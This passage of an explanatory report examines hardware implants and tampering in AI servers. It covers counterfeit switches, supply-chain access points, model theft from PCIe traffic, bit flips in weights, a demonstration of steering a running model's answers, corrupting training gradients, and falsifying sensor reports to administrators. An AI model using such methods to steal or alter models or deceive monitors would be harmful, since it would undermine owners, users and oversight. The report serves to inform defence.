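One of the counterfeits had a small extra circuit on the underside of its processor board, wired to the I²C bus between a memory chip and the main processor. The memory chip held the code for a security unit inside the processor, and that unit checks the signatures on the switch's other start-up software.

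The security unit reads its own code from the memory chip twice. It checks the signature on the first copy and then runs the second. The implant let the first copy through unchanged and replaced some bytes in the second, so the unit ran altered code after approving the genuine copy. Engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", and the genuine switch had it too.

From there the attack continued in software:

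1. The altered security code weakened the signature check. In certain cases it compared only the first two bytes of the data, which leaves just 65,536 possible values.
2. The switch therefore accepted a modified boot loader, the program that starts the main software.
3. The boot loader read in Cisco's genuine software and let it pass its signature check.
4. It then changed that software in memory, so that the software no longer tested whether the switch was authentic.

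The upgrade almost certainly overwrote the modified boot loader. The authenticity test then ran, failed, and gave the counterfeit away.

F-Secure found the trick by recording the traffic on the bus. The pattern of requests was the same as on the genuine switch. The investigators saw that the second read returned different data only when they compared its contents with those of the first. The memory chip still held genuine code, as the flash chip did in Hudson's demonstration.

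The second counterfeit was more elaborate. Its makers had redesigned the board and replaced the memory chip with an unknown one, and someone had removed the markings with a laser. Janushkevich thought this took considerable investment, and that the makers either had Cisco's design files or had worked hard to copy the board.

This is much stronger evidence than Bloomberg offered, because the investigators had the part, a recording of what it did and a genuine device for comparison. It shows that people outside a laboratory have built an implant that changes code as it passes between two chips, and that the implant reached a paying customer who didn't know about it. Games-console modchips do similar things, but their users usually want them.

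The devices were switches, not servers, and the people who altered them probably did it for money. Every change that F-Secure could read helped bypass the authenticity checks. Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a backdoor. This conclusion is less certain for the second switch than for the first, because the second had an unknown chip holding apparently encrypted data that F-Secure could not analyse. Even without a backdoor, the weakened signature check could help an attacker who had already broken into the switch over the network keep their access.

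The case also limits Schneier's argument about easier methods. The counterfeiters would presumably have rewritten the firmware if they could, because that costs nothing per unit, but the signature check blocked them, so they used a hardware implant. Spies may likewise find added parts more attractive as manufacturers protect server firmware better.

### Claims about AI hardware

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). It told the company to explain the risk and hand over supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that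 such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, so it should not be read as a finding that a backdoor exists.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It later repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that a secret control built into a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit.

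In May 2025, American lawmakers from both parties proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers such as NVIDIA to build in a way of tracing chips smuggled abroad. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill also left open the possibility of remote kill switches. The Chinese regulator mentioned such proposals in its statement. But a proposal to require tracking in future chips is not evidence that existing chips contain it, and if anything suggests that the lawmakers thought the feature was missing.

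Neither the regulator nor NVIDIA has settled the question in public. The regulator's statement included no measurement or circuit that others could check, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in denying the claim.

Even if the regulator was right, the H20 would not contain a hardware implant, because the alleged technology is built into the chip, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Comparing a board with its design files would therefore not reveal an extra part. The alleged functions, reporting the chip's location and shutting it down on command, also don't involve changing messages between chips.

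### Trackers in the boxes

Two weeks later, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (Reuters, 2025) described real devices added to AI servers. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to reach China illegally. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro.

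Most of these trackers were in the packaging. But two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips that had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers.

The evidence is good but incomplete. The sources are anonymous, and the US government has not officially confirmed the practice, as The Decoder notes. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, and NVIDIA said it does not put secret tracking devices in its products. Neither statement contradicts the report, because one source said the authorities can install trackers without telling the company. The practice also has a clear precedent. Reuters cites a court decision about a 1985 case in which US customs officers intercepted a crate of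 equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

A criminal case against two people accused of illegally shipping AI chips to China offers some further support. An affidavit quotes a message telling one of them to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing NVIDIA's H200 chips. The message proves only that the sender was worried about trackers. Two resellers in China also told Reuters that they regularly inspected servers for trackers.

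Reuters describes devices that report where a server is. Such a tracker can run on its own battery and needs no connection to the server's circuits, so it avoids the difficulties with contacts, timing and signal quality that an implant on a fast link would have. It can't read or change the office worker's payment order. The reports do suggest that someone can open an AI server between the factory and the customer, leave a device inside and send it on, but attaching a working implant to one of the server's links would be much harder.

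### How much does the lack of reports prove?

| Case | Best public evidence | Was there an added part? | Did it alter messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit Cisco switches | Physical examination and recorded bus traffic | Yes | Yes, start-up code |
| NSA interceptions | The NSA's own leaked documents | In some catalogue entries | FIREWALK could insert network data |
| Trackers in AI servers | Several anonymous sources | Yes, in some servers | No sign of it |
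| Supermicro boards | Anonymous officials and a second-hand account, against firm denials | Alleged | Unclear |
| H20 chips | A regulator's claim, against NVIDIA's denial | Not alleged | Not alleged |

None of these cases is a confirmed implant that altered messages in an AI server. The most recent case is from August 2025, so such an implant could have been found since then.

The absence of a confirmed case counts for more against some kinds of attack than others. Suppose there are *k* implants in use, and each has the same small chance *r* that someone finds it and makes it public. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that the public hears nothing is

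(1 − *r*)ᵏ

Nobody knows *r*, but if it were one in a thousand, the chance of hearing nothing would be 99 per cent with ten implants in carefully chosen servers, 37 per cent with a thousand implants, and about one in 22,000 with ten thousand. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against the mass tampering that Schneier doubted, but almost no evidence against a handful of implants aimed at one AI company.

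The real figures are probably less reassuring than those from the formula. Detections of identical implants are not independent, because an inspection that misses one copy will tend to miss them all. Owners may also keep a discovery secret to protect their reputation or because a government asks them to. The counterfeit switches were discovered only because an upgrade broke them, and a better-designed spy implant might never cause such a fault.

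Disclosure can also take years. The IRONCHEF page dates from July 2008, but the public first saw it when someone leaked it in December 2013. The NSA had classified it until 2032. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks went into full production only in 2026, so there has been very little time for anyone to find and report an implant in one.

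## Who could fit an implant, and when?

The NSA intercepted servers on their way to customers, and the counterfeiters altered switches before selling them. Someone who wants to tamper with an AI server has other opportunities, because many people handle its boards before the server runs a model and several more handle them afterwards.

A board begins as a schematic, a diagram of its parts and the connections between them. Engineers turn the schematic into a layout, which fixes the position of every part and trace. A factory etches the traces into copper sheets and presses the sheets together into a bare board, and an assembly plant solders on the parts. A system integrator such as Dell, Gigabyte or Supermicro then builds the boards into trays and racks and tests them.

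Manufacturers outsource much of this work to different companies, often in different countries, because it is cheaper and faster. Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Big Hack Explained* that outsourcing has made the original manufacturers lose control over the life cycle of their boards. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) see opportunities for attack at every stage of a board's life. The table lists the stages for an AI server board, with rough estimates of how many boards an attacker could reach at each one.

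| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | How many boards | What might catch it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic and layout | Designers, contractors, anyone who hacks their network | The choice of parts and the connections between them | Every board made from the design | A review by engineers outside the design team |
| Fabrication | Staff at the board factory | Traces and inner layers | A batch or a whole production run | Electrical tests of the bare board, X-rays |
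| Assembly | Plant staff, component distributors | Parts on the board | A batch | Comparison with the design files |
| System integration | Staff who build and test racks | Boards, connectors, cables, firmware | One customer's order | The customer's own tests, attestation |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouse staff, customs officers | Parts of a finished machine | One shipment | Seals, comparison with factory photographs |
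| Installation and use | Data-centre staff and contractors | A tray, card or connector | One machine or a few | Cameras, entry logs, later inspections |
| Repair | Technicians, repair depots, suppliers of spares | Any part they handle | A few, or more through a pool of spares | Comparison with photographs from before the repair |
| Resale | Brokers and refurbishers | Almost anything | One lot | The buyer's inspection |
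| Disposal | Recyclers and scrap dealers | Parts that return to use | Parts from many old boards | Authentication of reused chips |

An altered schematic is probably the hardest change to catch. Factories and inspectors use the design files as their golden reference, the trusted version they compare a suspect board against. If the extra part is in those files, every altered board will match them. But the attacker has to join the design team or break into its network, and the change has to get past engineers who know what each part is for.

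If a factory adds a part without changing the design files, comparing the board with those files can reveal the addition. A doctored replacement for a genuine component is harder to detect. If a distributor supplies it in the right packaging, the assembly plant will mount it unknowingly, and an inspector will see a part of the right size in the right place.

### Reaching many boards or choosing one

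People who work on a board early can reach many copies of it, but they may not know where each copy will go. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 36 processor boards, so at 1,000 racks a month the factories must turn out at least 36,000. Suppose someone alters one board in a hundred at random. The chance that a rack contains at least one altered board is

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30 per cent

About 360 altered boards a month would therefore reach nearly a third of the racks. Many of those racks would belong to customers who don't interest the attacker, and each altered board is another chance for someone to discover the scheme. Custom designs make targeting easier, because a factory that builds a management module for one cloud company knows who will receive it.

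An attacker who acts later in a board's life can choose the target but reaches fewer machines. Repair provides good cover because fresh solder and new parts look normal on a repaired board. If the data centre keeps a pool of spare trays, a doctored spare may go into whichever machine fails next.

Parts of doubtful origin can come close to entering a sensitive network. Mehta and colleagues describe a man convicted in 2010 over cloned Cisco network parts that he had bought. The parts were meant for US Marine Corps networks in Iraq. The case involved counterfeiting, and the account mentions no implant.

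A scrapped board is mainly useful for study. Harrison and colleagues distinguish attacks on a machine at the attacker's desk from attacks on a machine in service. At the desk, an attacker can extract secrets and work out how the board operates, with no risk that an owner will notice. A person who later gets a few minutes with a working server of the same model will already know where to attach the implant.

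### What each attacker needs

**A supplier** has the most time and the best equipment. Mehta and colleagues call tampering during manufacture "seeding" and tampering in transit "interdiction". They say seeding requires detailed knowledge of how the target company operates. The supplier never has to visit the customer, but gets only one attempt because the board doesn't come back after it ships. The implant must keep working with firmware that the customer installs years later. An update that changed the headers Hudson's implant looked for would probably have disabled it.

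**An interceptor in transit** can target a particular customer by reading the destination on the label. The interceptor must know the exact model in advance and will probably practise on an identical machine, because a delivery that arrived weeks late would raise questions. They must finish the work in one visit and leave the packaging looking untouched. A single replacement tray or network card is much easier to unpack in secret than a full rack, and data centres presumably receive these parts all the time.

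**An insider at the data centre** may know which machines run the valuable model. The insider can also return, which makes it easier to get recorded data out of the building, because a listening implant can store the data until it is collected. If someone else has prepared a doctored card or tray, the insider needs little soldering skill and can swap it in during one visit. But pulling a tray out of a working rack interrupts the model and sets off alarms, so a careful insider would wait for a real fault and an order to repair it.

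**The owner or operator** becomes the adversary when someone else has to trust the machine. A company might rent GPUs to run a model whose weights it wants to keep secret. An inspector might need to confirm that a data centre is keeping to an international agreement on AI. In both cases, the owner or operator has physical access to the servers and a reason to cheat.

Limits on size, heat and power matter much less to an owner. It can use an interposer the size of a suitcase, with its own power supply and fan, because everyone who can see the device works for the owner. The owner needs to know little in advance, because it can experiment as often as necessary and ruin several machines while learning. It only has to keep the customer's remote checks from failing.

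A cloud operator can steal a model by altering only one server, because it decides which server runs each customer's work and can send the valuable job there. An owner can also remove the tampering equipment before an inspector visits and refit it afterwards, unless an enclosure or a sensor would detect tampering between visits.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that economic pressure and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight. The main attacker he considers is a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and the harder case is a state with physical access to the chips. His concern is the unauthorized unlocking of more than 10,000 chips, which takes far more work than tapping one server, so a billion-dollar budget would be more than enough to tap one. NVIDIA's protected mode protects against part of this threat,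 but not against an owner who opens the GPU package.

### What a serial number can miss

To rule out tampering between the factory and the data centre, a buyer needs a complete record of who held the machine. Two export-control cases from 2026 show how easily that record can become incomplete, though neither involves an alleged implant.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of a server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send the company's restricted AI servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors don't name the company, but Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) identifies it as Supermicro. Supermicro was not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its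 rules.

According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed that it would use them itself. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking replicas. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and security cameras filmed them doing it.

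The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging for the government inspection to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the inspecting officer. His plea makes the account of the dummies more credible, but it doesn't settle the case against the others. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder denies the charges.

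An inspector who only counts cases and reads stickers can't tell a server from an empty replica. Switching the machines on would expose the replicas, and so would requesting a signed attestation report from each GPU, because a replica has no GPU to sign one. Neither test would necessarily expose an implant, because the GPU on a tampered board is still genuine and its signature is still valid. To rule out an implant, someone also has to examine the board between the chips.

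The indictment also describes a period when a logistics firm had the servers out of their original boxes. The people involved wanted to hide the servers' destination and had no evident reason to open the machines. But a spy with the same access could have opened them, and the new packaging would have hidden any damage to the old.

The second case concerns a single rack. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of NVIDIA's previous-generation Blackwell GPUs, was at a data centre in Shanghai. The Straits Times ran the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese firm had offered the rack as security for a loan, and the loan documents gave its serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer. NVIDIA's chief executive had once said such racks were too big to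 smuggle, since they can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company had relied on customers' written promises not to divert its servers and did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was a sample unit, that Gigabyte said it had all the required export permits, and that Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting the chips.

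The serial number identified the manufacturer and the first buyer, but nobody who handled the rack after that. The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is also a document, and the Supermicro case shows that a serial number can be separated from its machine. A buyer worried about implants would need a record of each handover, and preferably a way to check the machine at each one.

Buyers of diverted servers are probably the most exposed to tampering. They get machines from strangers and can't easily complain to the manufacturer. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that it provides no service or support for such systems, so someone else has to repair them, which gives another person access to the board. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports NVIDIA's argument that these servers get no official software updates either. Known firmware flaws may therefore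 stay open, and an attacker who can use one doesn't need an implant.

### Why not attack the software?

Software attacks are cheaper than implants, and they spread without anyone entering a building. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. The attacker published a malicious package under the same name as one of PyTorch's components, and the standard installation program downloaded this public copy instead of PyTorch's own. The package collected user names, system settings and files from the victim's home directory and sent them out. Smith and Ingram also report that more than 100 malicious models turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that others were still appearing a year later.

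An attacker can often reach the BMC without an implant. Mehta and colleagues mention flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that allowed remote access through a virtual USB connection and could have given an attacker control of the server. Supermicro released fixes for three generations of its boards in September 2019. A manufacturer can end a software attack with an update, but an implant stays until someone finds and removes it. Mehta and colleagues accept that hardware attacks take more time and resources, but argue that they can do more damage because they provide long-term, hidden access.

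That persistence matters more the more often the owner wipes the machine. Suppose an attacker wants access for five years, each reinstallation removes the malicious software, and each new break-in carries a 5 per cent risk of discovery. If the owner reinstalls everything twice a year, the attacker must break in ten times and has a 60 per cent chance of never being noticed (0.95¹⁰). If the owner wipes the server every week, for instance because it rents the server to a new customer each time, the attacker must break in 260 times, and the chance falls to about one in 600,000. An implant has to be installed only once, although any later inspection could find it.

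These figures somewhat overstate the appeal of hardware implants. An attacker who has found a reliable way in can reuse it at little extra risk, and malicious firmware may survive if the owner reinstalls only the operating system. If the machine doesn't check the firmware properly, an attacker can get much of an implant's persistence at a lower price.

Better firmware checks leave hardware as one of the few remaining routes for attackers and may push them towards it, as happened with the counterfeit Cisco switches, but they also make hardware attacks more difficult. Harrison and colleagues point out that many defences against board tampering, such as signature checks on firmware, are already necessary against software attacks. A server that rejects altered firmware will reject it whether the change came over the network or from an implant on the wire. To get through, an implant must exploit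 a flaw in the check, such as the switch reading its code twice, or act on something that cryptography doesn't cover, such as a reset line or a power regulator.

Software is almost always a better choice than an implant for a criminal on another continent. A state with its own interception teams might still choose an implant for a well-defended server with no internet connection, because a remote break-in may be impossible.

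A trusted execution environment may stop a server's owner from taking a customer's secrets through software, which would be easier than tampering with the hardware. But the owner already has physical access, which is the hardest thing for other attackers to get. If the customer's model is worth far more than a few ruined servers, tampering by the owner is probably a more realistic threat than a chip added secretly at the factory.

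## What would reading or altering these messages do to an AI model?

An attacker can steal a model or its users' prompts just by reading the data on a tapped link. An attacker who can alter the data can change the model's outputs, corrupt its training, or send false reports to the people or software monitoring the machine. The data for each attack travels on different links.

| Effect | Data the attacker needs | Links that carry it |
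|---|---|---|
| Theft | Weights, prompts, answers | Memory bus, PCIe or NVLink-C2C; also the front-end network for prompts and answers |
| Changed outputs | Weights, intermediate results, answers | The same links, and NVLink between accelerators |
| Corrupted training | Gradients, the corrections that accelerators exchange while a model learns | NVLink within a rack, network cards between racks |
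| False reports | Temperatures, power readings, error logs | Management buses and the BMC's own network connection |

### Stealing a model from PCIe traffic

A model's weights have to be loaded onto the accelerator before the model can run, and in many servers they arrive over PCIe. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild the whole model. The paper considers a company that pays a yearly fee to run another firm's model on its own premises and wants to keep using it without paying. Even if the machine's software protects the model well, the company can put a recorder between the processor and the GPU.

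The recorder was a commercial protocol analyser, which engineers use to test PCIe links. The researchers tried it with three NVIDIA consumer graphics cards, one at a time. The recording was hard to interpret because NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of its GPU commands, many packets arrived out of order, and only 1 to 2 per cent of the millions of packets were useful. The researchers therefore started with models they already knew and noted which small GPU program each type of layer used. Then they ran the target model on a single image, put the packets in order, matched the programs to layers and read off the weights.

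They recovered three image-recognition models in this way. One read handwritten digits and had about 545,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers). The other two sorted small pictures into categories and had about 15 million and 274,000 parameters. Each model took between 5 and 17 minutes to rebuild. On 10,000 test images, the copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals, at 98.25, 93.59 and 91.45 per cent.

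These models were tiny by today's standards. The analyser could store 4 GB in each direction, and a 500-megabyte model produced slightly more traffic than that. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a larger instrument or recording the model a few layers at a time. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would be 2,000 times as large as the 500-megabyte one. If it were spread evenly over 72 GPUs, each would hold about 14 GB, so a recorder on one GPU's link would capture little more than 1 per cent of the model. An owner could move the recorder from link to link and reload the model each time, but a hidden implant would capture only the share that passed it.

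Prompts take up far less space than the model. A thousand-word document is about six kilobytes, so the analyser's 8 GB would hold more than a million of them. Prompts may also be more useful than the model to a spy who wants to know what an office asks its assistant.

The Hermes attack is largely obsolete on servers that encrypt PCIe traffic. Zhu and colleagues named this encryption as a defence but noted that ordinary GPUs couldn't do it. The H100 can, in its protected mode, and Gu and colleagues expect this to make reconstructing a model from bus traffic harder. The attack remains relevant to older hardware and to servers whose operators leave the protection off. Encrypted traffic also probably still shows some patterns of bus access. Zhu and colleagues list an earlier attack that used such patterns to predict part of a model's structure, without recovering any weights.

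### What one wrong bit does to a weight

The simplest way to change an output is to alter the answer after the model has produced it, such as by changing "Pay £200" to "Pay £900". This affects one request. Altering an intermediate result on NVLink also affects the request in progress, but the attacker would find the effect much harder to predict. Changing a weight affects every user until the machine reloads the model.

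The damage depends heavily on which bit changes. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit gives the sign, *s*. Eight give the exponent, *E*, which sets the number's rough size, and seven give the fraction, *F*, which makes it more precise. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128)

For 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and the exponent is 126, which gives 2⁻¹. The table shows the result of flipping one bit.

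| Bit flipped | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01111110 | 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 | 01111111 | 0000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.504 will almost certainly not harm a model, but changing it to 1.7 × 10³⁸ will, because the largest number bfloat16 can hold is only about twice that. When the accelerator multiplies the weight by an input greater than 2, the result overflows, and the error spreads to everything calculated from it.

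Most weights in a trained model are well below 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is zero and flipping it makes them enormous. An attacker therefore needs to know where a weight starts in the data, but not what the weight does. If flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption, and the data has no integrity protection, this would presumably work even on weights the attacker can't read.

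Some models store weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead. Flipping one bit then changes a weight by at most 128 of the 256 steps, so an attacker usually has to choose the bits more carefully.

### What have bit-flip studies found?

Many experiments on flipped bits use Rowhammer, a software technique that accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. These experiments don't involve added hardware, but they show what happens to a model when its stored numbers change.

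In 2025 researchers in Toronto used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, in an attack they named GPUHammer. Flipping one exponent bit could ruin a model, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the accuracy of an image model fell from 80 per cent to as little as 0.1 per cent. The model was trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories, so 0.1 per cent is no better than guessing. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, so the result doesn't show that the same technique works on the HBM in an AI server.

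Models with 8-bit weights are only slightly more robust against an attacker who knows them well. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut the accuracy of the image model ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. It also cites work in which fewer than ten flips made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, useless.

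These small numbers depend on knowing the model. Attackers typically use the weights to calculate how much each bit affects the model's errors, flip the most damaging one and repeat. This requires a copy of the model, which they can easily get if the developer has published it but must otherwise steal. Flipping thirteen random bits in an 8-bit model would probably do far less harm. An implant would also have to recognise the chosen bits as they passed. Even with Rowhammer, precise changes are difficult. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* describes research on one such attack, which changes a single bit in a 32-bit weight, as more theoretical than practical.

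An attacker who changes the software instead doesn't need to know the model. In a later attack called GPUBreach, the Toronto team edited one instruction in an NVIDIA library that does the arithmetic for most AI systems. The accuracy of well-known image models fell from as much as 80 per cent to roughly zero, and response times hardly changed, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. PCIe carries GPU programs as well as weights, and Zhu and colleagues recovered some of these programs from their recordings. An interposer on an unencrypted link could presumably make a similar edit in transit, but neither team tried it.

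Defenders can look for the effects of a change as well as the change itself. Rahaman and colleagues propose counters inside the accelerator that record statistics about each layer's results and compare them with those of a clean model. The detector was up to 98 per cent accurate on image models and 74 to 95 per cent on language models, and made answers about 10 per cent slower. It should work however the weights were altered, because it measures the calculations that use them.

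Sabotage that makes an assistant suddenly produce nonsense can soon put it out of service, but a spy would usually prefer a model that works normally except on chosen subjects. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a chip-level trojan that can force a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a trigger, but needs extra circuits inside the chip.

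### Eclypsium's demonstration on a running model

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker can also steer a language model by changing its weights while it runs. NVIDIA was its partner, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). A CNN report carried by Scripps News describes two of the results. The altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

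The attack went through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card of the same type as the BlueField-4. From there an attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers said that the attack took less than a minute and that the user would see no sign of it.

Eclypsium also warned that a small change could make a model more likely to write code that checks security certificates less strictly, or to choose an unsafe software component (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). These effects would be harder to notice because programmers would probably take either for an ordinary mistake.

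To carry out the attack, an attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and someone must have disabled certain security settings. The network access is plausible. Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the security researcher HD Moore found 123 vulnerabilities in the management controllers of eight suppliers. In the company networks that Moore's firm sampled, these vulnerabilities raised the share of BMCs that an intruder could enter without cracking a password from about 12 per cent to one in three. Another Eclypsium researcher had already broken the start-up protection of an older DPU, the BlueField-3, and used the card to attack the host's memory, as Lyakhov describes in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*.

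NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that the protections depend on how customers configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them and considered the attacks fundamentally the same as any others that use direct memory access. NVIDIA and FitzPatrick were in effect both saying that the method of access was familiar, so the new part is what the attacker did with that access.

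The demonstration supports the claim that someone who can write to an AI server's memory can change a model's answers on chosen subjects without obviously breaking it. It used no implant, so it doesn't show that an added part could get that access. A malicious PCIe card with the same permissions as the DPU could presumably make the same changes. Using an interposer on the link would be harder, because it has to alter each weight in the instant it passes, whereas Eclypsium's attack could take most of a minute to find and change data already in memory. With any of these methods, the attacker must also know which weights to change, which probably requires a copy of the model and some trial and error.

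Where the settings are lax, a remote attacker doesn't need an implant to do this damage.

### Corrupting a training run

During training, a model processes examples and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The gradient is the list of adjustments: for each weight, it gives the direction and strength of the change. In a common arrangement, each of *N* accelerators has a copy of the model and works on different examples. The accelerators then average their gradients, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and all make the same change to each weight, *w*:

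*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

Here *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Accelerators can calculate the average by passing a running total from one to the next. Suppose accelerators A, B, C and D have gradients of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 for one weight. A sends 0.02 to B, which adds its own value and sends 0.03 to C. C adds its value and sends 0.06 to D. D adds its value and sends the total, 0.08, round to the others. Each accelerator then divides the total by four to get the average, 0.02.

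If an interposer between B and C changes the 0.03 to −0.13, D's total becomes −0.08 and the average −0.02. All four accelerators then move the weight by the right amount in the wrong direction. This result is inferred from the arithmetic, not from an experiment on a tampered link. The other training effects described below are also inferences.

A plain average doesn't limit how large a single contribution can be. If someone flips the top exponent bit of A's 0.02, it becomes about 6.8 × 10³⁶, and the other three values no longer matter. But a smaller change has less effect as the number of accelerators grows. To move the average by 0.001 in a run with 10,000 accelerators, an attacker has to change one contribution by 10, which is 500 times the typical gradient in the example.

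Ordinary checks catch some of this:

- *Link checksums* catch random noise but not an interposer's changes.
- *Error-correcting memory* catches bits that flip while in storage. If a gradient was already wrong when it arrived, the memory will carefully preserve the wrong value.
- *Limits in the training software* catch enormous values. Teams commonly cap the size of each update and watch for sudden jumps in the model's error. If something goes wrong, they can go back to a saved copy of the model.
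- *Comparing the accelerators' copies of the model* exposes a total that someone altered on its way to only one of them. It doesn't expose the change between B and C, because all four accelerators received the same wrong total.

A team could also repeat a few steps on other machines and compare the results. This would probably catch a substantial change, but it uses expensive computing time. Small differences are normal even without tampering, because computers round their results and can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order.

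A small error in one step would probably do little lasting harm, since later gradients push the weight back. An attacker who wants to slow a rival's training has to keep interfering, for example by setting part of the running total to zero at every step. The model would then learn more slowly or end up worse, and the team might blame the data or the model's design.

Planting a hidden behaviour would be much harder. Smith and Ingram describe an attack on training data that taught a model to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. A model learns from such a picture by applying the gradient computed from it, so inserting that gradient on a link should have the same effect as adding the picture to the training data. But the attacker would have to calculate the gradient from weights that change at every step, and finish before the message is due. An owner with spare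 accelerators might manage this, but a part hidden under a connector almost certainly couldn't. Someone with access to the training data could get the same result much more easily.

Successful corruption would last longer than any change to a running model. The altered weights would go into the saved model and from there to every server that runs it, including servers nobody has tampered with.

### False reports to administrators and monitors

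Administrators rarely see an AI server in person, so they rely on its reports of temperature, power use and faults, many of which come through the BMC. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that the host's own security tools monitor only the layer above the BMC. It describes an HPE server on the public internet whose management login page displayed a ransom note. In the note, the attacker claimed to have encrypted the server's data, which nobody has confirmed. The attacker had certainly changed what administrators saw on the page, and evidently got in over the network.

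An implant on a management bus could falsify sensor readings. Suppose a sensor reports 95 °C over I²C as the byte 01011111. On this bus, a simple implant can only turn ones into zeros. If it clears the fourth bit from the left, the BMC receives 01001111, or 79 °C. With a plain reading like this, the implant can make a chip look cooler than it is but never hotter. Some systems add a checksum to each reading. The implant would then have to make the checksum match too, which is hard to do by only turning ones into zeros.

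A falsely low temperature could make the BMC slow the fans. The chip would then heat up and probably reduce its speed to prevent damage. Smith and Ingram list slower performance and floods of false alarms among the new aims of attackers on AI systems. A convincing false alarm could also help an insider gain physical access, because it might prompt a repair order that lets them install a doctored spare.

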